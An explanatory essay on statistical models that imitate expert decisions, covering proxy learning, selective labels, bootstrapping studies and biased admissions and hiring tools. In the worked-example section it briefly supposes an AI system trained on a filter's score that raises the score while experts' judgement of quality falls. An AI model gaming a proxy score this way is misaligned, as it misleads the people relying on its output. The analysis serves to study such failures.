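# Models trained to imitate expert judgement, and the proxies they learn

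## What a model trained on expert decisions can learn

An imitation model is a statistical model that predicts what an expert, or a group of experts, would decide about a candidate, such as a university applicant, a chemical compound, an X-ray image, an essay or a research proposal. Organisations build these models because they have more candidates than experts have time to review. A few experts judge a sample of candidates, and a learning algorithm fits a model to their decisions (the expert labels). The model then selects from a much larger pool the candidates that the experts would probably have approved, and nobody reviews most of the others.

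University departments were trying out models of expert decisions in the 1970s, using a few numbers per applicant. The newest use is in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers there want AI systems to write research proposals in bulk, so they need a way to sort them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers prefer. The paper argues that a model good at this could replace some of the feedback those researchers now give.

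Experts mostly cannot write down the rules they judge by, so designers turn to the record of their past decisions, even though applying written rules would be simpler. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes the judgement of research as tacit knowledge that a whole field holds and no single member can fully explain. In its tests, leading language models given written criteria still scored close to chance and tended to choose the favourable categories. The record of past decisions reflects the tacit criteria, along with everything else that influenced those decisions.

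### The target of the training

Let x be the features of a candidate that the model sees. Let y be the expert's label, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Let s be 1 if the candidate actually meets the criterion (for example, if the proposal is sound) and 0 if it does not. The training data contain x and y but rarely s, because determining s takes years, costs money, or is impossible.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for software that supports decisions in medicine and child welfare, between the unobserved quality the expert has in mind and the recorded stand-in the model gets. They add that the expert often knows things that are not in x. A doctor may have a test result that came in an hour ago, and a social worker may have heard something on the phone.

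Training fits a function f(x) to make the average error on the labels small. Suppose the error is squared, and experts approved a share p of the candidates with features x. If the model outputs f for all of these candidates, its average error is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². The slope of this in f is 2(f − p), so the error is lowest at f = p. The logarithmic loss that most classifiers use is also lowest there. With plenty of data and a flexible model, the output therefore approaches P(y=1|x), the chance of approval. The user of the filter cares about P(s=1|x), but the calculation does not involve s.

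How far apart the two are depends on the kind of mistakes experts make. Write a(x) for the share of sound candidates with features x that the experts approve, and b(x) for the share of unsound ones they approve. Then

P(y=1|x) = b(x) + [a(x) − b(x)] × P(s=1|x).

Suppose a and b are the same for every x, with a larger than b. The chance of approval then rises linearly with the chance of soundness, so a model of approval ranks candidates exactly as a model of soundness would. Tired or careless experts who err at random therefore do little damage, given enough labels. Errors that depend on x do the damage. If experts approve unsound proposals more often when the prose is good, b(x) rises with the quality of the prose, and so does the model's score. More labels from the same experts will not fix this, since the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

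The labels also reflect the judgement of whoever gave them. *TIGER* (2026), which presents a system that generates research ideas to suit one researcher's taste, trained five copies of the same language model, each on ratings from a different source: two human researchers and three language models playing the part of researchers. On pairs of ideas that the second human had rated, the copy trained on that person's ratings picked the preferred idea 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the copy trained on the other human's ratings and 46% for the copy trained on ratings from a model named Haiku.

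### Where proxies come from

A proxy is a feature that correlates with the criterion or the label in the training data but is not itself the criterion. Proxies get into a model in three ways, which need different fixes.

Experts take shortcuts, too. Much of the evidence comes from reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of AI answers and then use to steer a language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer answers are over-represented among those people choose and that annotators reward answers that flatter their views. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 such comparisons and found that when only one answer had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A model that learns to favour lists from these choices is predicting its labels correctly. Cleaner training will not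 remove the habit, and only different labels or information about outcomes could show that the experts were relying on a shortcut.

Other proxies are traces of how people made the records. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they already believed were cancerous, so the ink marked their judgement on the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the detector predicted reasonably well despite having learned very little about pneumonia. Such proxies can arise even when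 the experts label every case correctly, because the fault is in the input x. The remedy is to clean x, but someone has to notice the proxy first.

A model can also learn to favour surface features that the experts hardly use, or even dislike. To find these, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, people judged 100 such pairs, with three votes per pair, and four reward models judged the same pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs for list formatting, which is consistent with a shortcut copied from people. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon, and likewise for vagueness. Yet the training labels favoured jargon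 only slightly. When only one answer contained jargon, people had picked it 54.4% of the time. Across the features studied, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference.

Training seems to have turned a weak pattern into a rule. Some of the gap could also come from the judges of the rewritten pairs, who may have had different tastes from whoever labelled the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding training pairs in which the padded version loses. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is still high.

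### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual check on a model is to set aside a random part of the labelled data before training and see how well the model predicts it. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but misses a proxy that also holds in the set-aside data.

In a toy example from 2020, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on similar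 pictures could not have distinguished these rules, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

In the same year, D'Amour and colleagues named the general condition underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same expected error. They retrained models for medical images, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting values. The retrained models scored about the same on held-out data but behaved differently on specially designed tests.

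They distinguish underspecification from the problem of the ink marks. Where the doctors' ink contains information that the picture lacks, the best-scoring predictor has to use it, so every retrained copy will have the same defect. When a task is underspecified, a predictor that uses the criterion would score just as well as one that uses a proxy, and which one training produces is a matter of luck. A developer who retrains several times and compares the copies can therefore detect underspecification, but not a proxy that improves the score. Both papers mostly concern image classifiers and other systems long since replaced, but their argument about what a held-out test can show rests on logic and still applies.

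### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 research proposals, 200 are sound, and the experts judge every one correctly, so y equals s. A surface feature, such as a tidy list of experiments, appears in 180 of the sound proposals and 80 of the 800 unsound ones. A filter uses only this feature.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature (passed) | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Lacks the feature (rejected) | 20 | 720 | 740 |
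| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The filter classifies 180 + 720 = 900 of the 1,000 proposals correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Precision, the share of passed proposals that are good, is 180/260, or 69%. Recall, the share of good proposals that pass, is 180/200, or 90%.

Accuracy flatters here, because a filter that rejected everything would already score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If A is the observed agreement between two judges and C is the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each of them approves, then

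κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The filter passes 26% and the experts approve 20%, so chance agreement is C = 0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.644, and κ = (0.9 − 0.644)/0.356, or about 0.72. Rejecting everything gives a kappa of zero. A kappa of 0.72 is respectable by the standards of human judges, and a developer who saw these figures might well use the filter.

Now let the pool change. The new proposals come from an AI system that gives every one of them a tidy list of experiments, and 20% of them are sound, as before. The filter passes them all. Precision is 20%, the same as picking at random, and kappa is zero. Compare a second filter that can really detect soundness, with some errors, and that passes 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. On the original 1,000 it would produce the very same table. On the new pool it would still have a precision of 69%. (The example assumes only that the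 AI system writes this way by habit; if a developer trained it on the filter's score, the score could keep rising while the experts' own opinion fell, which is over-optimisation.)

The feature and soundness differ in 100 of the table's 1,000 cases, so a suspicious developer could look only at the 260 proposals that have the feature and check whether the filter ranks the 180 sound ones above the 80 others. A feature-only filter gives them all the same score. D'Amour and colleagues call this a stratified evaluation. They also describe shifted evaluations, which measure performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way, and contrastive evaluations, which change one thing about an item and check whether the output changes. The rewritten answers of Bharadwaj and colleagues are a contrastive test. If the feature had appeared in all 200 sound proposals and in no others, stratifying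 would have been useless, and someone would have had to write new proposals to test whether the filter relied only on the feature.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used word frequencies in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints to flag those probably drafted with a language model. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among unflagged papers, but a lower chance among flagged ones. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference in 2024 showed the same reversal.

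This is worse than the worked example, where the proxy only becomes uninformative. A filter that was fitted to older papers and relies on complexity would favour the weaker new ones. However, the detector misses text that authors edited heavily, and the study does not establish cause. It also measures quality only indirectly, through publication, which is itself a decision by experts.

Experts may also stop using the proxy before the model does. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelancing site that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. An imitation model trained on callbacks from before the tool would have kept favoring tailored letters after employers had largely stopped.

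### Wrongly rejected candidates stay out of sight

Users of the filter in the example will eventually read the 260 proposals that passed, find that 80 are unsound, and complain. Nobody has reason to read the 740 rejected ones, which include 20 sound proposals. So using the filter tends to reveal its precision but not its recall. The rejects can be audited, but this is tedious. A random sample of 100 would contain between two and three sound proposals on average, and about one sample in twenty would contain none.

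Statisticians call the general difficulty the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the standard illustration. A court wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, but it can observe this only for defendants a judge released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal version in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and a similar problem in medicine, verification bias, to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, so estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy are biased.

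Let d be 1 if the expert selected the candidate and 0 otherwise. The record holds the product d × s. A funded project that failed and a project that was never funded are both recorded as zero, and they can be told apart only if d is also recorded. Statistical corrections generally require that every kind of candidate had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because the cases that experts find easiest to turn away never enter the labelled data. The expert may also have acted on information outside x. For this situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range that contains the answer. Narrowing the range to a single value requires the further assumption that, given x, selection was unrelated to the outcome.

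A developer therefore faces an awkward choice between training a model to predict the experts' decisions and training it to predict outcomes. Decisions are the wrong target, but they are recorded for every candidate the experts saw, while outcomes, which are nearer the right target, exist only for the candidates the experts let through. In the simulations of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), hiding the outcomes of screened-out cases did not affect a model of the human decision, but it made every method that used outcomes perform worse.

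### Agreement between experts is not a ceiling

An imitation model can match its experts better than they match one another, contrary to what people often say. A short calculation shows how.

Suppose that a group of experts has a consensus on each yes-or-no question, and that each expert independently gives the consensus answer with probability q. Two experts agree when both give it or both miss it, so they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². TASTE estimates expert agreement on its pairs of proposals at 77%. Setting q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77 gives q ≈ 0.87. A model that always gave the consensus answer would then match any one expert about 87% of the time, ten points above the rate at which experts match each other, because only the expert could depart from the consensus.

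The 87% figure depends on the experts being equally reliable, which they may not be. In TASTE the reference labels come from researchers who reported strong confidence after a discussion, and Baig and colleagues checked them against scores from others who had rated the same proposals. If the reference researchers gave the consensus answer 95% of the time and the others 80%, agreement would again be 77%, and a perfect model of the consensus would score 95% against the reference labels. The figure also depends on the experts' errors being independent. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume only that one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right. Under that assumption, the product of two annotators' accuracies cannot exceed their rate of agreement, so two equally accurate annotators who agree 77% of the time are right at most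 88% of the time. They could be right far less often, because experts who share a shortcut will agree with each other, and with a model that has learned the shortcut, even when it gives the wrong answer.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim by simulation. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with a probability that depended on a single number, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. Richie and colleagues then varied the noise, made the annotators differ in strictness, and hid from the model a second number that the annotators used. In 46 of 54 settings, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. The second number was hidden in all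 eight exceptions, and the model's output was also noisy in seven of them. So when an imitation model falls short of the agreement between its experts, it is reasonable to suspect that the experts are using information the model lacks.

Predicting an expert's answer is a different task from reporting what is true of the proposal, even when a model agrees with the experts more often than they agree with one another. It therefore makes sense to check three things about such a model. The first is what the labels recorded, which could be a considered verdict, a hurried score, a later outcome, or one person's taste. The second is how closely the model matched the labels, after correcting for chance and compared with the rate at which the experts match each other. The third is whether anyone tested the model on cases where the criterion and the likely proxies favoured different answers, and what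 it did.

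## Models of committees that select university and job applicants

In 1971 Robyn Dawes published a study of how his own department, psychology at the University of Oregon, chose its graduate students. The admissions committee rated each applicant using test scores, transcripts and letters of recommendation. Dawes fitted a linear model to those ratings, which means that the model multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Its three features were the applicant's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test; the undergraduate grade point average (GPA); and a rating of how selective the undergraduate college was. People had picked all three because they believed more of each was better, so the model had little room to learn anything strange, although it could still learn the wrong weights.

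### The Oregon cut-off

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that a statistical cut-off to screen out the weakest applicants would have removed 55% of those the committee considered and rejected, without removing anyone it accepted.

Before the department adopted the cut-off, Dawes tested it on the following year's applicants. He told the other committee members that they would see only people who had passed, but he included some who had failed and who seemed to him to have a strength that grades and test scores missed. No colleague noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, another above it had a comparable one.

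Few filters are audited this well. The readers did not know which files had failed, so the filter's decisions could not sway them. But the cut-off had to reproduce these same readers' decisions, so the audit showed only that the filter rejected nobody the committee wanted. It did not test whether the committee was right to turn those applicants down.

The department later published a revised formula, based on GRE scores and GPA, and told applicants their chances at each level above the threshold. Some people complained that this was dehumanising. The university also collected fewer application fees, because people could now see when they had no chance of admission.

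### Predicting how students turned out

In the spring of 1969, Oregon faculty members rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding), according to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings. *A case study of graduate admissions* (Alpha Architect, 2013), a summary of the 1971 paper, gives correlations of 0.21 for GPA alone and 0.25 for the model of the committee. A model with the same three features, fitted to the faculty's later ratings instead of the committee's, had a correlation of 0.38 on students left out of the fitting.

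So the committee predicted slightly worse than one number from the transcript, even though its members had read the letters. Dawes concluded that the committee was making its judgement worse by trying to take other qualities into account.

The figures are well known but imprecise. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the 0.19. The usual 95% confidence interval for a sample that small runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so the difference between 0.19 and 0.25 means little.

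The comparison also has a selective labels problem, because only admitted students received faculty ratings. The committee admitted the students it rated highly, so its ratings varied less among them than among all applicants. A narrower range lowers a correlation, and selection probably lowered the committee's correlation with faculty ratings more than any single feature's, because the committee selected on its own ratings. The true gap between the committee and the outcome model may therefore be smaller than the gap between 0.19 and 0.38.

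### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Goldberg (1970) provided better evidence in *Man versus Model of Man*, which reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's eleven scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate linear model to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and then compared the psychologist and the model against those diagnoses.

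The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's correlated 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it imitated. Overfitting does not explain this, because when Goldberg built each model on a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Bootstrapping is psychologists' term for fitting a model to an expert's judgements and then using it in the expert's place. The model can be more accurate than the expert because, as Goldberg put it, a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently on different occasions. This variation can only reduce accuracy, and a fitted formula removes it by giving the same profile the same rating every time.

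The model also leaves out anything useful the clinician does that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores mean something only in combination. Goldberg used an equation from earlier work on judgement to weigh the loss against the gain. It has four ingredients:

- Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses (0.46).
- Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the clinician's ratings (0.77 on average).
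- G is the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas (0.68).
- C is the correlation between what the formulas miss in the diagnoses and what they miss in the ratings (0.08).

The accuracy of the clinician and of the model are then

clinician = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

model = G × Re.

The model scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Clinicians' departures from the formula reduce that to 77%, about 0.24, but some of those departures reflect real insight, which adds back about 0.05. The sum of 0.29 is close to the observed 0.28, allowing for rounding and for averaging over 29 people. Clinicians therefore had a little skill that the models could not copy, but they lost slightly more through inconsistency than they gained from that skill.

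If a model helps by removing experts' inconsistency, it should help little once that inconsistency has been removed another way. Goldberg checked this by averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, so that their random errors largely cancelled. The average rating scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model of the average rating scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Having several experts label the same cases can therefore do more good than modelling one of them, though it takes far more of their time.

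### The errors that stay in

In his 1971 account of bootstrapping, Dawes wrote that a model can extract sound principles from an expert's unsteady judgement, provided that the expert's deviations are not systematically related to the features being considered. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from Cronbach and Gleser in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

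In Goldberg's data, the model of the pooled ratings reaches 0.33, while the best linear formula reaches 0.46. Because the model is perfectly consistent, the equation attributes the whole gap to G, which is 0.72 for the pooled ratings. The psychologists as a group were putting the wrong weights on the scores. A simple published formula, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two, reached 0.44. A model of a typical clinician did 0.03 better than the clinician, and a model trained on outcomes would have done about 0.15 better still.

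In the 1971 paper, Dawes had credited the expert's sound principles, but he soon came to doubt that bootstrapping drew on expertise at all. "I was wrong," he wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He had asked a research assistant to scale every feature so that more was better, then build 10,000 linear models with random positive weights for each dataset. Dawes also tried giving every feature the same weight. The table gives each method's average correlation with the true answer.

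| What was predicted | Judges | Model of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Model of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
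| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Dawes wrote that the random models outperformed the models of experts in his examples. By his own table they did so in three rows of five, and in one of those by a hair. For the clinicians and the ellipses, the judges' weights were worth something. Equal weights beat the judges' weights in every row. (They sometimes beat the outcome model as well, which Dawes puts down to samples too small to give stable weights.)

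The third row may be the most informative, because those judges had no part in selecting the students and their weights still did worse than random ones. At Oregon, the admissions committee's weights did worse again, though the narrow range of admitted students may partly explain this.

Dawes later thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict survival time, but a statistical combination of the coded features did.

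A random positive weighting works only because someone has already chosen relevant features and knows whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Newer models that read whole files or research proposals learn from the labels which features to use, so they could give weight to something irrelevant, such as the font. The robustness that Dawes found with three or eleven hand-picked numbers is therefore no evidence that these models are robust.

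Bootstrapped models did not always beat the experts they imitated. Libby had 43 bank loan officers judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of them 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some of the financial ratios, which were highly skewed, and found that 72% of the models now beat their officers, so whether a model outperforms its expert can depend on the form of its features.

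Experts can also outperform a model when they have information it lacks. Dawes, Faust and Meehl mention two medical studies in which doctors who had seen the patients did better than a formula. They add that the formula might have done as well if someone had recorded what the doctors noticed.

### Bail judges and the predicted judge

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. They see the defendant in court, which should give them an advantage over any model of their decisions that has only the file. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tested whether it does in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their main algorithm predicted what defendants would do if released, and in their simulations it allowed less crime or less jailing than the judges' decisions. They also trained a "predicted judge", an algorithm that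 predicts what the judges would decide. It follows the same approach as Goldberg's model of the clinician, but uses modern machine learning instead of a weighted sum and real decisions instead of a rating exercise.

The predicted judge did better than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that, on balance, judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from seeing things that weren't in the file. The judges treated noise as signal, and that noise might be a judge's mood or a striking but uninformative feature of the case, such as the defendant's appearance (later work examines judges' reactions to faces).

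An imitation model averages out the effects of a judge's moods, but not necessarily the judge's reaction to appearance. If judges are harsher on men who look poor, and the file includes an address, the model can use the address to reproduce part of that harshness. The success of the predicted judge therefore supports only the first half of the bootstrapping claim, that imitation removes random error. Detecting systematic error requires a comparison with outcomes.

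That comparison has a selective labels problem, because no outcome exists for people whom the real judge jailed but the predicted judge would have freed. Judges may also care about things that the predicted outcome leaves out, so some of their apparent errors may reflect different aims. The bail study has far more data than the Oregon one, but it still relies on assumptions about outcomes that nobody could observe.

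### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first sorting of applicants. According to "A blot on the profession", a 1988 editorial in the medical journal *BMJ* (text held by the AI Incident Database), he wanted to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. There was also a hope that the program would remove inconsistencies in how the admissions staff did the job. The school was applying the case for bootstrapping to real admissions.

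The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School used from 1982 to 1986. The program used data on past admissions to score applicants from their standard university application forms. Once its choices matched the selection panel's in 90–95% of cases, the school made it the main initial screen.

In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality, which then handled such complaints, that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that Franglen replied to him, "It used to be worse," which Collier took as confirmation.

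The Commission investigated and published its report in February 1988. A minister said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *St George's Medical School*) that the school accepted the allegations were proven and had changed its admissions procedures.

The school could not have detected any bias from the program's high match with the panel. If the panel was marking people down for their names, a program that did the same would match it better than one that did not. The match may also have been less impressive than it sounds. If, for illustration, the panel and program each picked a quarter of the applicants, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, and 90% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.73.

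The make-up of the student body did not reveal the bias either. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* notes that black and Asian students seemed to be well represented in every year at St George's. A biased filter can still produce that result. If 30% of a school's applicants belong to some group, and the filter passes them at two-thirds the rate of everyone else, they still make up 22% of those who pass. The school then looks open compared with one where few members of the group apply. To find the bias, someone has to compare applicants with similar qualifications, or change the name on a form and run the program again.

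The program probably learned this proxy from the experts. It was designed to reproduce the panel's choices, and it largely did. Burke and Collier had recently accused several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection, so the practice was not limited to this program. However, the program disagreed with the panel in 5–10% of cases. If women and applicants with non-European names did worse under the program than under the panel in those cases, the program exaggerated the panel's bias.

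Removing a panel's inconsistency can increase the effect of its bias. For example, a panel might take two points off for a foreign name and also make random errors with a standard deviation of two points. Among applicants whose qualifications put them one point above the line for an interview, it will interview about 31% of those with foreign names and 69% of the others. A program that learns the panel's rule exactly and applies it without error will interview none of those with foreign names and all of the others. The program deducts the same two points as the panel, but it doesn't make the random errors that lifted some applicants with foreign names back above the line.

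One advantage of a program over a committee is that outsiders can test it by changing an applicant's name and running it again, which they can't do with a past meeting.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

By the early 2010s the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin was receiving more doctoral applications than its committee could review in the traditional way. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen describe the system they built to help. It learned from the department's past admissions decisions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. It presented the prediction as a score like those human reviewers gave, and explained which features of the applicant had influenced the score most.

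The department used the scores to spend less time on applicants with very high or very low scores and focus full reviews on those in between. With GRADE, the committee carried out 362 full reviews for 588 applicants, 38% fewer than if each applicant had received just one. The reduction would be much larger for committees that normally assign two or more readers to a file.

The department began using GRADE in 2013 and stopped in early 2020, according to Texas Standard's *UT quietly ends use of algorithm to evaluate computer science PhD applicants*. Few people outside the department had heard of it until that December, when the department announced the decision in a reply to critics on Twitter. According to the AI Incident Database, the department said it was committed to addressing the lack of diversity in computer science, was aware of "the potential to encode bias" in systems like GRADE,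 and had therefore phased it out. Inside Higher Ed reported that some critics thought the department should never have used GRADE, because the people who write such systems put their own biases into them.

The department's statement describes a risk, but it does not identify any feature that GRADE misused or any group that lost places as a result. This case is therefore quite different from St George's, where an official body investigated. If GRADE did use a biased proxy, the proxy most likely came from the committee, whose decisions were the labels. GRADE's explanations could have helped a reviewer notice such a proxy, for example by showing that the university an applicant attended raised the score. The reviewer would still need data on outcomes to judge whether graduates of that university make better researchers, because the committee's past decisions do not show this.

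Sorting files by score creates a further problem if the developers later retrain the model. If an applicant gets a low score and is rejected without a close reading, the next version is trained on that rejection as an expert's decision, although it is mostly the previous version's prediction. Retraining would therefore reinforce any mistake the model made about some kind of applicant. A department can guard against this by giving a random sample of low scorers a full reading, with the scores hidden from readers, much as Dawes did at Oregon.

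### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

The best-known case from industry is an experimental Amazon tool that never became a regular part of hiring. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, that a team at Amazon had been building programs to review CVs since 2014. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral, according to Arab News' version of the story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

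In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman describes two of the proxies. Amazon's tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's sports team, and candidates who had attended certain women's colleges. Goodman argues that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data will reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce, and presumably few of Amazon's engineers had gone to those colleges.

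On this account, the recruiters need not have disliked women's colleges. If 800 men and 200 women apply and recruiters hire exactly 10% of each sex, they hire 80 men and 20 women. Penalising the word "women's" would not help a model tell the hired from the rejected, because women are 20% of both groups. But a model that scores candidates by their resemblance to the hires will favour men, because most of the hires are men.

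The proxy would then come from the make-up of the records and the designers' choice of target. If Amazon's model instead learned to separate hired from rejected applicants, a penalty on the word "women's" would suggest that the proxy came from the recruiters' decisions, or from some other difference between the men and women who applied. People outside the company cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the labels.

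Amazon's engineers tried to repair the tool by making it treat the offending terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*, the company gave up by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. The worry was reasonable, because a CV contains hobbies, job titles, dates of career breaks and habits of phrasing, many of which may correlate with sex. If training rewards a model for preferring men's CVs, removing one of these clues makes the model rely more on the others.

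The Arab News version also reports a less well-known reason for the closure, that the tool was returning results almost at random. If so, Amazon would have had to abandon it even if it had treated men and women alike.

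## Models of chemists who choose compounds

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules a drug company should make and test next. The candidates come from automated screening, suppliers' catalogues and software that designs new molecules, and there are far too many for anyone to review them all. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Novartis with a pool of 1.8 million molecules that had already passed several automatic filters. For an earlier study, the company sent chemists about 4,000 molecules over two months. At that pace, one chemist would need 76 years to get through the pool.

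Software can apply written rules, such as a limit on molecular weight or a list of reactive groups, but chemists turn down many molecules that break no rule. It takes years to find out whether a molecule leads to a drug, so developers who want to go beyond written rules have mostly trained models on chemists' opinions.

### Five chemists at Taisho

An early attempt, from the Japanese company Taisho, is described in *Development of a Method for Evaluating Drug-Likeness and Ease of Synthesis* (Takaoka, Endo and colleagues, 2003). Five chemists scored 3,980 compounds for drug-likeness, a loose term for having the properties a medicine needs, and for how easily a chemist could make derivatives. The five did not agree well, with scores that correlated with one another at 0.50 to 0.63 for drug-likeness and 0.40 to 0.56 for synthesis. Takaoka and colleagues therefore gave up on ranking the compounds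 and trained models to recognise only those that all five chemists had rejected, which were 39% of the set for drug-likeness and 21% for synthesis.

A neural network classified 79% of the test compounds correctly for drug-likeness and 88% for synthesis. But the chemists had unanimously rejected only a minority of the compounds in each test set, so a filter that passed everything would have scored about 68% for drug-likeness and 86% for synthesis. The network's accuracy on synthesis is therefore poor evidence that it was useful for that task, though it may have been.

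The drug-likeness network may also have exaggerated one of the chemists' tendencies, much as reward models did with jargon. The chemists tended to dislike compounds containing an atom with three of its bonds in rings. The five chemists unanimously rejected 56% of the 348 such compounds, compared with 38% of the rest. Takaoka and colleagues suggest that this dislike may explain why the network eliminated some compounds that the chemists had scored fairly well.

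### Nineteen chemists at Novartis

In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) modelled 19 Novartis chemists separately to study what each one looked for. All had doctoral-level training. Each chemist reviewed at least seven of eight batches of 500 fragments, small molecules that chemists use as starting points for building larger ones, and picked those they would be willing to follow up. For each fragment, they saw the structure, the number of heavy atoms and an estimate of how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water. The instructions were deliberately vague. To check the chemists' consistency, the study included 227 fragments in more than one batch.

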